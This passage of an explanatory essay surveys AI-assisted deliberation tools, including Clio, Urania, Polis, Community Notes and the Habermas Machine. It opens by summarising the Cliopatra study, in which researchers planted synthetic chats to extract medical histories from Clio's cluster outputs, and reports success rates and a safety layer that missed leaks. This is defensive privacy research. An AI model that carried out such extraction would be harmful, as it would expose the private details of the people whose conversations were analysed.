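Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. But the test used ordinary conversations, in which nobody was trying to defeat the protections.

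In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested how much a determined attacker could learn from Clio. They ran their own copy of it on synthetic medical chats mixed with real public ones, which put no real patient at risk. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. In a related experiment, Clio's last layer flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions that gave away a disease.

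The attack's success rate depended on which language model ran the system and how many chats it analysed. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack worked on 26% of targets in a pool of 1,000 chats, 8% in a pool of 10,000 and 2% in a pool of 100,000. A large pool therefore protects most people, but the few who remain exposed cannot tell that they are.

A team at Imperial College London audited the pilot's results for Anthropic and spent two weeks trying to identify users, but failed. Anthropic considers a Cliopatra-type attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study was taking place or what questions it would cover. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people those researchers know, could have that information.

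The audit does not settle this dispute, because the Imperial team worked from finished results and could not plant anything beforehand. Anthropic is probably right that few attackers would take the trouble, but its argument depends on what attackers are likely to do, so it gives no user a guarantee.

In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted criticises Anthropic for calling Clio private without thoroughly analysing possible attacks. He adds that Clio may not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because he assumed Anthropic was not publishing the data. That assumption does not hold for the pilot, whose cluster descriptions Anthropic published.

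### A formal guarantee and what it costs

The best-known formal guarantee is *differential privacy*. It limits how much the published results can depend on any one record, which here means one conversation. Let *x* and *x′* be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A procedure *M*, which involves some randomness, is differentially private if for every set of possible results *E*

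Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is close to 0, the results are almost equally likely with or without the conversation, so nobody can learn much about the conversation from them. If ε is 1, the conversation can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

A program can achieve this by adding random noise to its counts. Suppose 100 conversations mention an illness and ε is 1. With a standard kind of noise, the program has a 17% chance of publishing 101. If one of those conversations had never taken place, the true count would be 99 and the chance of publishing 101 would be 6%. Someone who sees 101 can't tell which happened, but the figure is accurate enough for most purposes.

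*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a system like Clio. Urania adds noise when it positions the clusters and when it counts the conversations in each. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the program adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the cluster descriptions sees only the most common keywords. Unlike Clio's privacy protections, Urania's guarantee doesn't depend on models following their instructions.

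The drawback is that Urania misses topics. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chats, then measured how many of the topics found by the simplified Clio were also found by Urania. In the table, ε is the total over all of Urania's steps, and the third column gives the largest factor by which one conversation could multiply the probability of a result, ignoring δ.

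| Liu and colleagues' label | Total ε | Largest multiple (e^ε) | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | about 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | about 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | about 3,000 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | about 150 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four privacy settings to about 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. A researcher looking for an unexpected pattern would therefore not know whether it was absent or the noise had hidden it.

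A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's surviving descriptions to those of the simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons. But it rated both sets poorly when it scored each system separately, with averages below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Even the "high privacy" setting offers a weak formal guarantee, and it covers only one conversation. If someone has ten conversations about the same illness, the ε for all ten together is ten times as large, so the guarantee is weaker still. The guarantee also doesn't protect people from the company, which still has the original text.

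A weak privacy guarantee can still hinder an attacker in practice. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania with ε set at 25, which in theory guarantees almost no privacy. The attack identified the correct disease between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 100% against Clio in the same experiment. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer trust the description. When they raised ε to 50, the attack was right at least 58% of the time, and 100% of the time with one model.

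For future studies, Anthropic plans the simpler change of substantially raising the minimum number of users in a cluster. This will also hide some patterns. In a sample of 250,000 conversations from different people, a minimum of 50 hides anything that fewer than 1 person in 5,000 mentions. A minimum of 500 would hide a drug reaction that 1 person in 1,000 described.

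## Finding agreement that people do not know they share

Clusters of conversations show what people talk about, but not whether they would agree with one another. Finding that out requires putting the same statements to many people and comparing their answers. The best-known software for this is Polis, which had been counting votes for about ten years before its developers tried adding a language model.

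### Mistakes about what other people think

Pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that a majority view is rare, can sustain itself. Suppose 70 of the 100 people in an office would like to drop the Monday meeting, but each of them guesses that only 20 colleagues agree. Nobody wants to look lazy, so they all attend without complaining. Each person takes the others' attendance as a sign that they value the meeting, and misleads them by attending too.

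An anonymous vote would correct the mistake, as long as the manager announced the result to everyone. If she told each person privately, they would all know the true figure but might still think their colleagues didn't, and hesitate to speak first. But if only 15 people wanted to drop the meeting and each had assumed that most of the office agreed with them, learning the result would make them less likely to speak up.

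Partisans also systematically overestimate how extreme the other side's views are, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *Position*. They cite the political scientist Alia Braley and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that people who value democracy may still abandon its norms if they expect their opponents to do so first. In experiments, Braley and colleagues told American partisans that the other side was more committed to democratic norms than they had thought. The participants then became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them.

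The result suggests that accurate information about other people can change attitudes without any new argument about the issue. But this problem suits that approach because many partisans, unlike the drivers on Braess's shortcut, would rather follow the rules as long as the other side does too. Braley and colleagues also relied on what people said in a survey, and attitudes may change again during a bitter election campaign.

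### Majorities, compromises and cross-group agreement

*Cross-group agreement* is support for a statement within each of several groups that usually disagree. It differs from a majority, which a single group can form if it is large enough, and from a compromise, in which each side gives up something it wants. Cross-group agreement may require no concessions, because the groups may already want the same thing for different reasons. For example, a taxi driver might want Uber drivers to carry insurance so that they have the same costs as he does, while a passenger might want them to carry it in case of a crash.

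Researchers call ranking by this kind of support *diverse approval*. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes it as one of several ways to rank material so that it bridges divides. Another method favours items that do not split their readers into supporters and opponents, and a third shows people material from sources they rarely see. Neither requires the groups to approve of the same item.

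### How Polis finds groups

The organiser of a Polis conversation asks an open question. Participants answer in short statements, each ideally making one point, and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. They cannot reply to statements, which prevents arguments in reply threads.

The votes form a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. The software records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). People rarely vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

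If there are 100 statements, each participant's votes make a list of 100 numbers. *Principal component analysis* reduces each list to two numbers that preserve as much of the difference between participants as possible. It finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining difference. These become the axes of a map where people who vote alike appear close together.

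The k-means method then sorts the people on the map into groups. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that makes the groups tightest and best separated. It doesn't analyze the text of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without any changes.

### Ranking statements by agreement

For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member would agree with a statement:

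P(agree) = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes cast in the group)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half when few people have voted. Small and colleagues then multiply the estimates for all the groups to score the statement. If one group strongly rejects the statement, its score falls, however large the other groups are.

Suppose Polis has found groups of 80 and 20 people, and everyone votes on three statements.

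| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 2 | 82% | 0.13 |
| Y | 52 | 14 | 66% | 0.44 |
| Z | 80 | 9 | 89% | 0.45 |

X scores (81/82) × (3/22) = 0.13, and Y scores (53/82) × (15/22) = 0.44. An ordinary vote would put X ahead, but Polis ranks Y higher because most people in both groups support it.

Z shows a weakness in the formula, which lets unanimous support in the larger group make up for weak support in the smaller one. Z scores slightly higher than Y even though 11 of the 20 people in the smaller group did not agree with it. Anyone looking for cross-group agreement therefore needs to check the votes in each group as well as the score.

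The score also depends on how many people saw a statement. If only two members of the smaller group voted on it and both agreed, the group's estimate would be 3/4, which is higher than the 16/22 it would get if all 20 members had voted and 15 had agreed.

Small and colleagues intend the formula to protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority, but it protects only those the software identifies as groups. Suppose the six people who did not support Y are all wheelchair users, and Y would make buses harder for them to board. Polis placed them in the same group as the 14 who supported it. If they had formed a third group, Y's score would have fallen from 0.44 to 0.08. Because Polis forms at most five groups, it will often not place a minority this small in a group of its own.

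### Agreement without groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), also rewards agreement across divides, but it doesn't sort people into groups. Users write notes about posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original model, which predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

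Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient this user is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program works out from the ratings alone. When both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the prediction. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal once the program has allowed for viewpoint. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note to the public if i_n was at least 0.40.

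Suppose μ is 0.5 and no user is especially lenient. Of 100 raters, 95 have a viewpoint of +1 and 5 have a viewpoint of −1. A partisan note with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0 gets a predicted rating of 1 from the 95 and 0 from the other 5, for an average of 0.95. A neutral note with f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.4 gets a predicted rating of 0.9 from everyone. Only the neutral note qualifies, even though the partisan note has the higher average.

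When the program fits the model to the ratings, it also penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint numbers. This favours attributing a note's popularity to viewpoint over simply raising i_n. The same model can handle other kinds of vote. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied it to statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had voted on, with "agree" in place of "helpful".

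In a Twitter survey in December 2021, users who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note. Notes chosen by a simple supermajority vote reduced agreement by 22%. But Twitter used this survey to pick its algorithm, so part of the chosen algorithm's lead may be due to luck. In a survey the following April, notes selected by that algorithm reduced agreement by 26%. In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

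Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Volunteer raters across the range of viewpoints had supported the notes, but this did not guarantee the same support among the public. Twitter also excluded raters whose ratings had matched the provisional verdict on fewer than 66% of notes. This rule removes careless and malicious raters, but it could also remove a minority that honestly disagrees.

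### More than one divide

In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues gave each person a single viewpoint number because a second one barely improved the predictions. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested a second number again on 212.9 million ratings from about 1.07 million people and found that it helped predict ratings the model had not seen. The first number placed people on a political scale from left to right. The second was largely independent of the first, and Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press.

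They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left and right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. For example, a note about vaccines might appeal to both left and right, but only to people who trust health agencies.

Withholding such a note may be right, since readers do disagree about it, and Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some of these notes may simply be less helpful. But a model with one scale records the note as having little appeal, without showing who liked it and who did not. The system's designers decide for everyone who uses it whether agreement between left and right is enough, or whether people who distrust institutions must agree too.

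### Uber in Taiwan

After mass protests in 2014, Taiwan's government asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to design a way of consulting the whole country. The result, vTaiwan, combines Polis with public meetings. Staff from the relevant government agencies must take part, according to *vTaiwan*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis. The first big test, in the summer of 2015, was how to regulate Uber.

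Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. Of the participants, 1,238 had voted often enough to stay in the analysis. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, report 1,737 participants and 47,539 votes, an average of about 27 each.

Polis divided the participants into supporters and opponents of Uber. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance and considered safety a top priority. Nearly everyone, including the taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport generally. Whether the groups agreed depended a lot on how a statement was worded. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that the taxi service could improve. A pollster who wrote all the questions in advance might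 have asked only about manners and found that the groups disagreed.

Moats and Tseng dispute the division into two camps. They see a single spectrum with two poles on the map of participants, which the software cut in half, and the statements suggest more varied positions. Their criticism casts doubt on Polis's neat description of two sides. It matters less for the finding on insurance, because a statement with strong support along the whole spectrum would have that support wherever the software made the cut.

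The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August 2015, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Representatives of Uber, the ministries and the taxi trade attended. In a transcript on SayIt, one of the organisers recalls that Uber agreed to give the government its insurance terms. A taxi company offered to launch a new class of taxi to compete with Uber if the government deregulated its fares, and the transport minister accepted. The ministry later revised several clauses of the regulations, according to Moats and Tseng.

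This did not end the dispute. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2016) was still arguing in December over how to regulate Uber, and objected that a plan for "diverse" taxis would still require special commercial vehicles and drivers. It is also hard to say how much Polis contributed to the settlement. The software showed that people wanted insurance, but Uber made its promise at a meeting with the minister, in front of a live audience.

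### Bowling Green plans for 2050

Leaders in Warren County, Kentucky, expect its population to double over the next 25 years, and their town halls had not drawn useful public participation. From 14 February to 17 March 2025 they used Polis to ask people in and around Bowling Green, the county's main city, what they wanted for the area. Nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes on thousands of ideas, according to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*.

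Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplied software that used the language model Gemini to summarise the results. Gemini sorts the ideas into topics and subtopics, summarises each subtopic from the statements in it, and then writes an overview based on those summaries. The software finds areas of agreement from the votes rather than from Gemini's reading of the text, which is sensible because an error by Gemini can misrepresent an opinion but cannot change how many people supported it.

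About 2,000 of Bowling Green's 65,000 residents took part in an earlier Polis conversation in 2018. The city was bitterly divided over national politics, but the conversation revealed that residents agreed on local matters such as traffic, the price of internet access and conflicts of interest among officials.

After the 2025 conversation, 90% of the local leaders surveyed said they better understood what the community wanted. They estimated that the report had saved them an average of 28 days of work. Within a month, bodies including the planning commission had begun planning how to act on the findings. Jigsaw names no policy that resulted, and it has an interest in showing that its software works. Turnout was high for an exercise of this kind, but participants may have differed from residents who did not take part.

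### How much to trust a summary

The leaders' answers measure satisfaction and speed. A summary could score well on both and still be wrong, because the readers who save the most time don't read the original comments and so can't check the summary against them.

In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), Polis's developers had the language model Claude sort the comments in the 2018 data by topic and found that the results matched what they expected from their own analysis. This was an informal check by people who already knew the data. The developers recommend that staff review and correct the topics, since a model can miss the context of a remark.

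The UK government has made a similar comparison. In May 2025 it announced that Consult, its tool for sorting replies to public consultations, had produced nearly the same results as officials on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. This comparison is more useful than a satisfaction survey, but the government was assessing its own tool. Consult could also agree closely with officials on which themes were most common but differ from them on the rare ones.

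Enríquez and colleagues favour using AI in public deliberation, but they acknowledge that language models often under-represent minority views in their summaries. Suppose residents send in 2,000 comments, and 40 of them mention wheelchair access. A summary could leave out those 40 and still represent 98% of the comments correctly.

Summarizing in stages can cause the same loss even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose the software sorts the 2,000 comments into 40 subtopics of 50 each, such as parks, buses and shops, and each subtopic contains one comment about wheelchairs. A fair summary of 50 comments might well leave out a point that only one person made. Since the model writes the overview from these summaries, the report then omits wheelchair access, the kind of hidden pattern people hoped the software would find, even though it came up in 40 comments, compared with 50 for parks.

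It would help to go through the original comments a second time, looking for concerns that cut across the topics. It would also help to link each sentence of the summary to the comments behind it, although links cannot reveal comments that are missing from the summary. Small, Vendrov and colleagues suggest turning a model's summaries into new statements for participants to vote on. Participants could then reject a false account of their views. But they would be judging what the model had written, and might not notice what it had left out.

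### When everyone agrees because the statement is vague

Vague statements score well in any system that rewards agreement. Suppose the groups of 80 and 20 also vote on "Our city deserves good transport", and all but one person in each group agrees. The statement scores 0.89, twice as much as Y, but it does not help the council decide whether to build a bus lane.

Language models can make this worse. In another of the 2023 experiments, the developers had Claude summarise the 2018 Bowling Green conversation and then write new statements likely to win consensus. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) compares the results with the residents' own most popular statements. Claude wrote that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents had voted 612 to 29 for better traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road, and 509 to 23 for officials to abstain from voting on projects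 they had a connection to.

Connor warns of "illusions of consensus", in which a group believes it has agreed but has nothing it can act on. She traces part of the vagueness to Claude's summary, which had already left out the names of streets and internet companies. The developers never asked the residents to vote on Claude's statements, so nobody knows how they would have voted. Newer models may write more specific statements, but asking for whatever is most likely to win agreement still encourages any model to be vague.

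The residents' votes are good evidence that broad agreement can have substance. Their statement about conflicts of interest would have stopped particular people from casting particular votes. One test of a statement is therefore to ask what it would rule out, and "good transport" fails that test because it rules out nothing that anybody was proposing.

Some statements pass that test only because people read them differently. Both sides of the Uber debate supported fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated. A taxi driver might take "fair" to mean that Uber's drivers need the same licence as his, while a passenger might take it to mean fewer rules for taxis. An organiser could check for this by asking people to vote on whether Uber's drivers should need that licence. If support then fell sharply in one group, the two groups had agreed only on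 the word "fair", not on what it meant.

Vague agreement still has some value. People who believe that their opponents want to wreck the transport system may be more willing to negotiate once they learn otherwise, much as the partisans in Braley's experiments became more committed to democratic norms. But they then have to settle the details. At the Taiwanese meeting, the organisers had six demands, asked each party in turn whether it would compromise, and tracked progress on a whiteboard. Uber agreed to disclose its insurance terms, a commitment the government could check, whereas endorsing fair regulation would not have committed it to anything specific.

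## Finding proposals that opposed parties can both accept

Polis can rank only the statements its participants write, so it cannot find a proposal both sides would accept if nobody has written one. A language model can draft new proposals, but how useful a draft is depends on what people need it for.

When a town disagrees about closing its High Street to cars, a council that wants to speak for the whole town needs a single statement that everyone can accept. If the council instead wants an accurate picture of opinion, it needs a set of statements, which may contradict one another, so that each resident can find something close to their own view. Shopkeepers and residents who want to end the dispute need a bargain that leaves both sides better off, which they can reach without agreeing about cars.

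### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, writes *group statements*, which are meant to express what a group's members can all accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on small groups, usually of five people, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

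Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the program counts the predicted rankings as votes. The members then see the leading candidates and rank them themselves. They write private criticisms of the winner, the program drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank those too, all without talking to one another.

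The method of counting can decide which statement wins. Suppose the statements are X (close the High Street all week), Y (close it on Saturdays) and Z (leave it open). Two people rank them X, Y, Z. Two rank them Z, Y, X, and one ranks them Y, X, Z.

| Comparison | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Y against X | 3 | 2 |
| Y against Z | 3 | 2 |
| X against Z | 3 | 2 |

Y wins because a majority prefers it to each alternative, even though only one person ranks it first. A count of first choices would have put Y last and left X and Z tied.

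The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. When the results run in a circle (X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X), it compares the strength of the chains of wins. The method also handles near-identical candidates, which a language model easily produces. If three people want a street closed on Saturdays and two want it left open, the model might draft three versions of the Saturday closing, and each supporter might prefer a different one. Leaving the street open would then win a count of first choices with two votes, even though every version of the closing beats it three to two in a pairwise comparison.

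People can defeat a compromise under the Schulze method by hiding their real preferences. If the two supporters of X pretend to like Z better than Y, Z beats Y by four to one, while Y still beats X and X still beats Z. Y drops out, and X and Z tie. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the supporters of X have traded the compromise for an even chance of getting their favourite or the option they like least. With the Habermas Machine, they could try this by writing opinions that hide their willingness to accept Saturdays. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that the machine relies on people giving sincere opinions and that people might learn to manipulate it. Participants in an experiment have little reason to try, because nothing they care about depends on the result.

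### What the experiments found

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training in writing group statements but were not professionals, and they could earn a large bonus if the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

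The machine's lead over the mediators was small. Its statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view. Its practical advantage is that it took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

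The criticisms improved the statements. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favoured it because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another test in which everyone wrote criticisms but one version of the machine did not receive them. Members still ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

The researchers also removed parts of the machine to see which mattered. The simulated election (the predicted rankings and the count) contributed most to the statements' success, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues. A person who asks an ordinary chatbot for a compromise gets a draft without this step. The model that predicted the rankings was trained on thousands of real ones, and it did better than a larger general-purpose model that was not. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since,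 so the result may be different today.

The researchers measured agreement within a group by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Using the machine raised the score by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the smaller side to the larger raises the score by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions.

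In 75 other groups, members read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and their division scores did not change. Reading other people's opinions was therefore not enough to reduce division. In the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, members converged by a similar amount, which suggests that any well-liked statement can have this effect, whether a person or a machine writes it.

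To find out whether minorities counted, Tessler and colleagues turned each opinion and statement into an embedding and measured its position on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then found the weight *w* that best fitted

position of statement = *w* × (position of minority) + (1 − *w*) × (position of majority).

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the people who disliked the first statement had the most to criticise. These positions are only a rough guide to what people thought, since they explained only about 41% of the variation in participants' own ratings.

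Although dissenters had more influence on the wording than their numbers would suggest, members' opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for three weekly sessions in spring 2023. These groups also became less divided. On five of the nine questions, different groups shifted in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit did not move.

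People in different groups could have shifted the same way because they found the same arguments convincing, or because the machine nudged them all in that direction. The researchers found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of opinion, but a sample this size may be too small to detect a modest one. The same team built the machine and ran the replication, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

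### What "common ground" means

Members of a group may endorse a statement without believing all of it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation but do not necessarily hold as deep personal beliefs. A statement of common ground might list shared values, or record what the group agrees on and what it still disputes. People may also accept an outcome they dislike because they consider the process fair. The researchers describe the machine's statements as proposals for further discussion, not binding policy.

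For the High Street, a list of agreements and disputes would probably be the most useful. From "We agree that shops need deliveries before ten, and we disagree about cars on weekdays", the council could see what is left to negotiate. But a program that looks for the most popular statement won't necessarily produce one like this. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that in large groups the machine might produce short, bland statements with little content. Connor found the same weakness in the consensus statements that Claude wrote for Bowling Green.

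One suggested method is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, find common ground in each, and then combine the statements ten at a time until one is left. Residents could check the statement at each level. But a concern that only one person in each group raises could disappear at the first level, just as comments about wheelchair access could disappear from a summary written in stages.

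Other critics object to the idea of deliberation built into the machine. A commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts the statistics but calls that idea too simple. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by the philosopher Alessandro Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. For Habermas, some agreement has to exist before the right kind of discussion can begin. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) says the machine gives humans a secondary role.

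Palomo Hernández has a point, because the participants never have to answer one another. The groups that only read each other's opinions do not settle the matter, since they could not reply either. A comparison with an ordinary moderated discussion would be more informative. Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that people who write to a machine miss the chance to build trust and empathy face to face, although they may be more candid in private. *Habermolt* (2026) would reduce the human role further by having AI delegates deliberate for people.

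The machine also finds common ground only among people willing to use it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was running it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A town that relied on the machine might therefore leave out many of the residents who distrust it, and present the result as acceptable to everyone.

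### A set of statements that represents everyone

On some questions, any statement that everyone accepts will avoid the main dispute. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a method for finding a *slate*, a short list of statements that together represent a group. The method combines language models with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

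If 100 people are to have five statements, each statement should represent 20 of them. Fish and colleagues call their standard *balanced justified representation*. In general, let *N* be a set of *n* people, *W* a slate of *k* statements, and *u*ᵢ(α) the rating that person *i* would give statement α. The slate meets the standard if there is a way ω of matching people to statements, with *n*/*k* people to each (rounded up or down), such that no group *S* ⊆ *N*, possible statement α and rating θ satisfy all of these conditions:

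- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement of its own;
- *u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in *S*, so they would all rate α at least θ;
- *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ for everyone in *S*, so they all rate the statement they were given below θ.

In the example, suppose 20 residents would all call some unwritten statement "excellent". The slate fails if none of them rates their assigned statement that highly, but one who does is enough for it to pass for that group. The rule covers every group of 20 and every statement that anyone could write. For any such statement, at most 19 people can therefore rate it at or above a given level while rating their assigned statement below that level.

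A simple procedure produces such a slate. In the first round, it looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, adds it to the slate, and assigns it to the 20 people who rated it highest. It then repeats the search among the other 80 people, and so on until everyone has a statement.

The procedure guarantees that if 20 people would all rate some statement at least θ, at least one of them ends up with a statement they rate at least θ. When the procedure first set one of them aside, all 20 were still available, so at least one statement had a 20th-highest rating of θ or more. The procedure must therefore have chosen a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least that high. The person set aside was among the 20 available people who rated the chosen statement highest, so that person must have rated it at least θ.

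The proof assumes that a language model can perfectly predict everyone's ratings and always find the best possible statement, but real models make errors in both tasks. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), calculates how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If predictions can be wrong by up to β, and a drafted statement can fall short of the best one by up to δ, the guaranteed rating falls by up to 2β + δ. Even with perfect drafting, predictions that were wrong by up to 0.93 could lower it by nearly two points, roughly from "exceptionally" to "very well".

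In August 2024 the researchers tried the method on opinions about abortion. They asked 100 US residents for their views and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. Three favoured abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

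A much simpler method did almost as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the original answers and asked it for five representative statements, 78 people gave those top ratings. Both figures are inflated because the researchers waited until people had rated the statements, then matched people to statements in the way that produced the highest average rating.

They could not establish whether either slate met the formal standard, because that would mean comparing it with every statement anyone might write. Instead, they tested each slate against the other's statements. The largest group with grounds to object had five members for their slate and nine for the simpler one, well short of the 20 needed for a violation. For important uses, they suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and rejecting the slate if any of those statements reveals a violation.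 This would protect people from a poor slate without requiring them to trust the model, but it could catch only omissions that a participant had put into a statement.

### A bargain in which both sides gain

A representative slate can show the council that shopkeepers and residents want different things, but it cannot determine what either should give up. Suppose they disagree about who may use the kerb in the morning and in the evening. Deliveries come early, so the shopkeepers value the morning at 10 and the evening at 3. Residents park after work, so they value the morning at 3 and the evening at 10.

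| Deal | Value to shopkeepers | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| Split both periods equally | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 | 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 |
| Shopkeepers take mornings, residents take evenings | 10 | 10 |

Both sides do better if they trade what they value less for what they value more, instead of splitting everything down the middle. Negotiators call this *logrolling*. The residents can accept such a trade without agreeing that deliveries matter, and neither side has to change its mind.

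Each side may miss the trade because it does not know what the other values, and each has a reason to keep its own values secret. If the shopkeepers admit that the evening is worth only 3 to them, the residents can demand the whole evening and 30% of the morning. The residents would then get 10.9 and the shopkeepers 7, which the shopkeepers might accept because it is still better than 6.5. A mediator who hears from both sides in private can suggest the even trade without revealing either side's values to the other.

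The gain from trading depends on how much the two sides' priorities differ. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, measure this difference as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sides' lists of values. For the kerb, the result is 1 − 60/109 = 0.45. It would be 0 if both sides cared about the two periods in the same proportions, and they would then gain nothing by trading.

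### AI mediators in disputes

Hale and Gratch had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball shirt. A language model played the buyer, who believed the seller had sent the wrong shirt. The seller had refused a refund, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over the refund, the two reviews and an apology. Some disputes had no mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had an AI mediator.

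The AI suggested a trade in 38% of its opportunities to step in, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more concrete. It might propose that the buyer return the shirt for a full refund and pay the postage, and that both sides update their reviews, whereas human mediators typically said that both sides would have to compromise.

The AI's suggestions did not clearly lead to better outcomes. Bargaining failed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, disputes with the AI mediator seemed to produce more total value than disputes with a human mediator, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Part of that value went to the simulated buyer.

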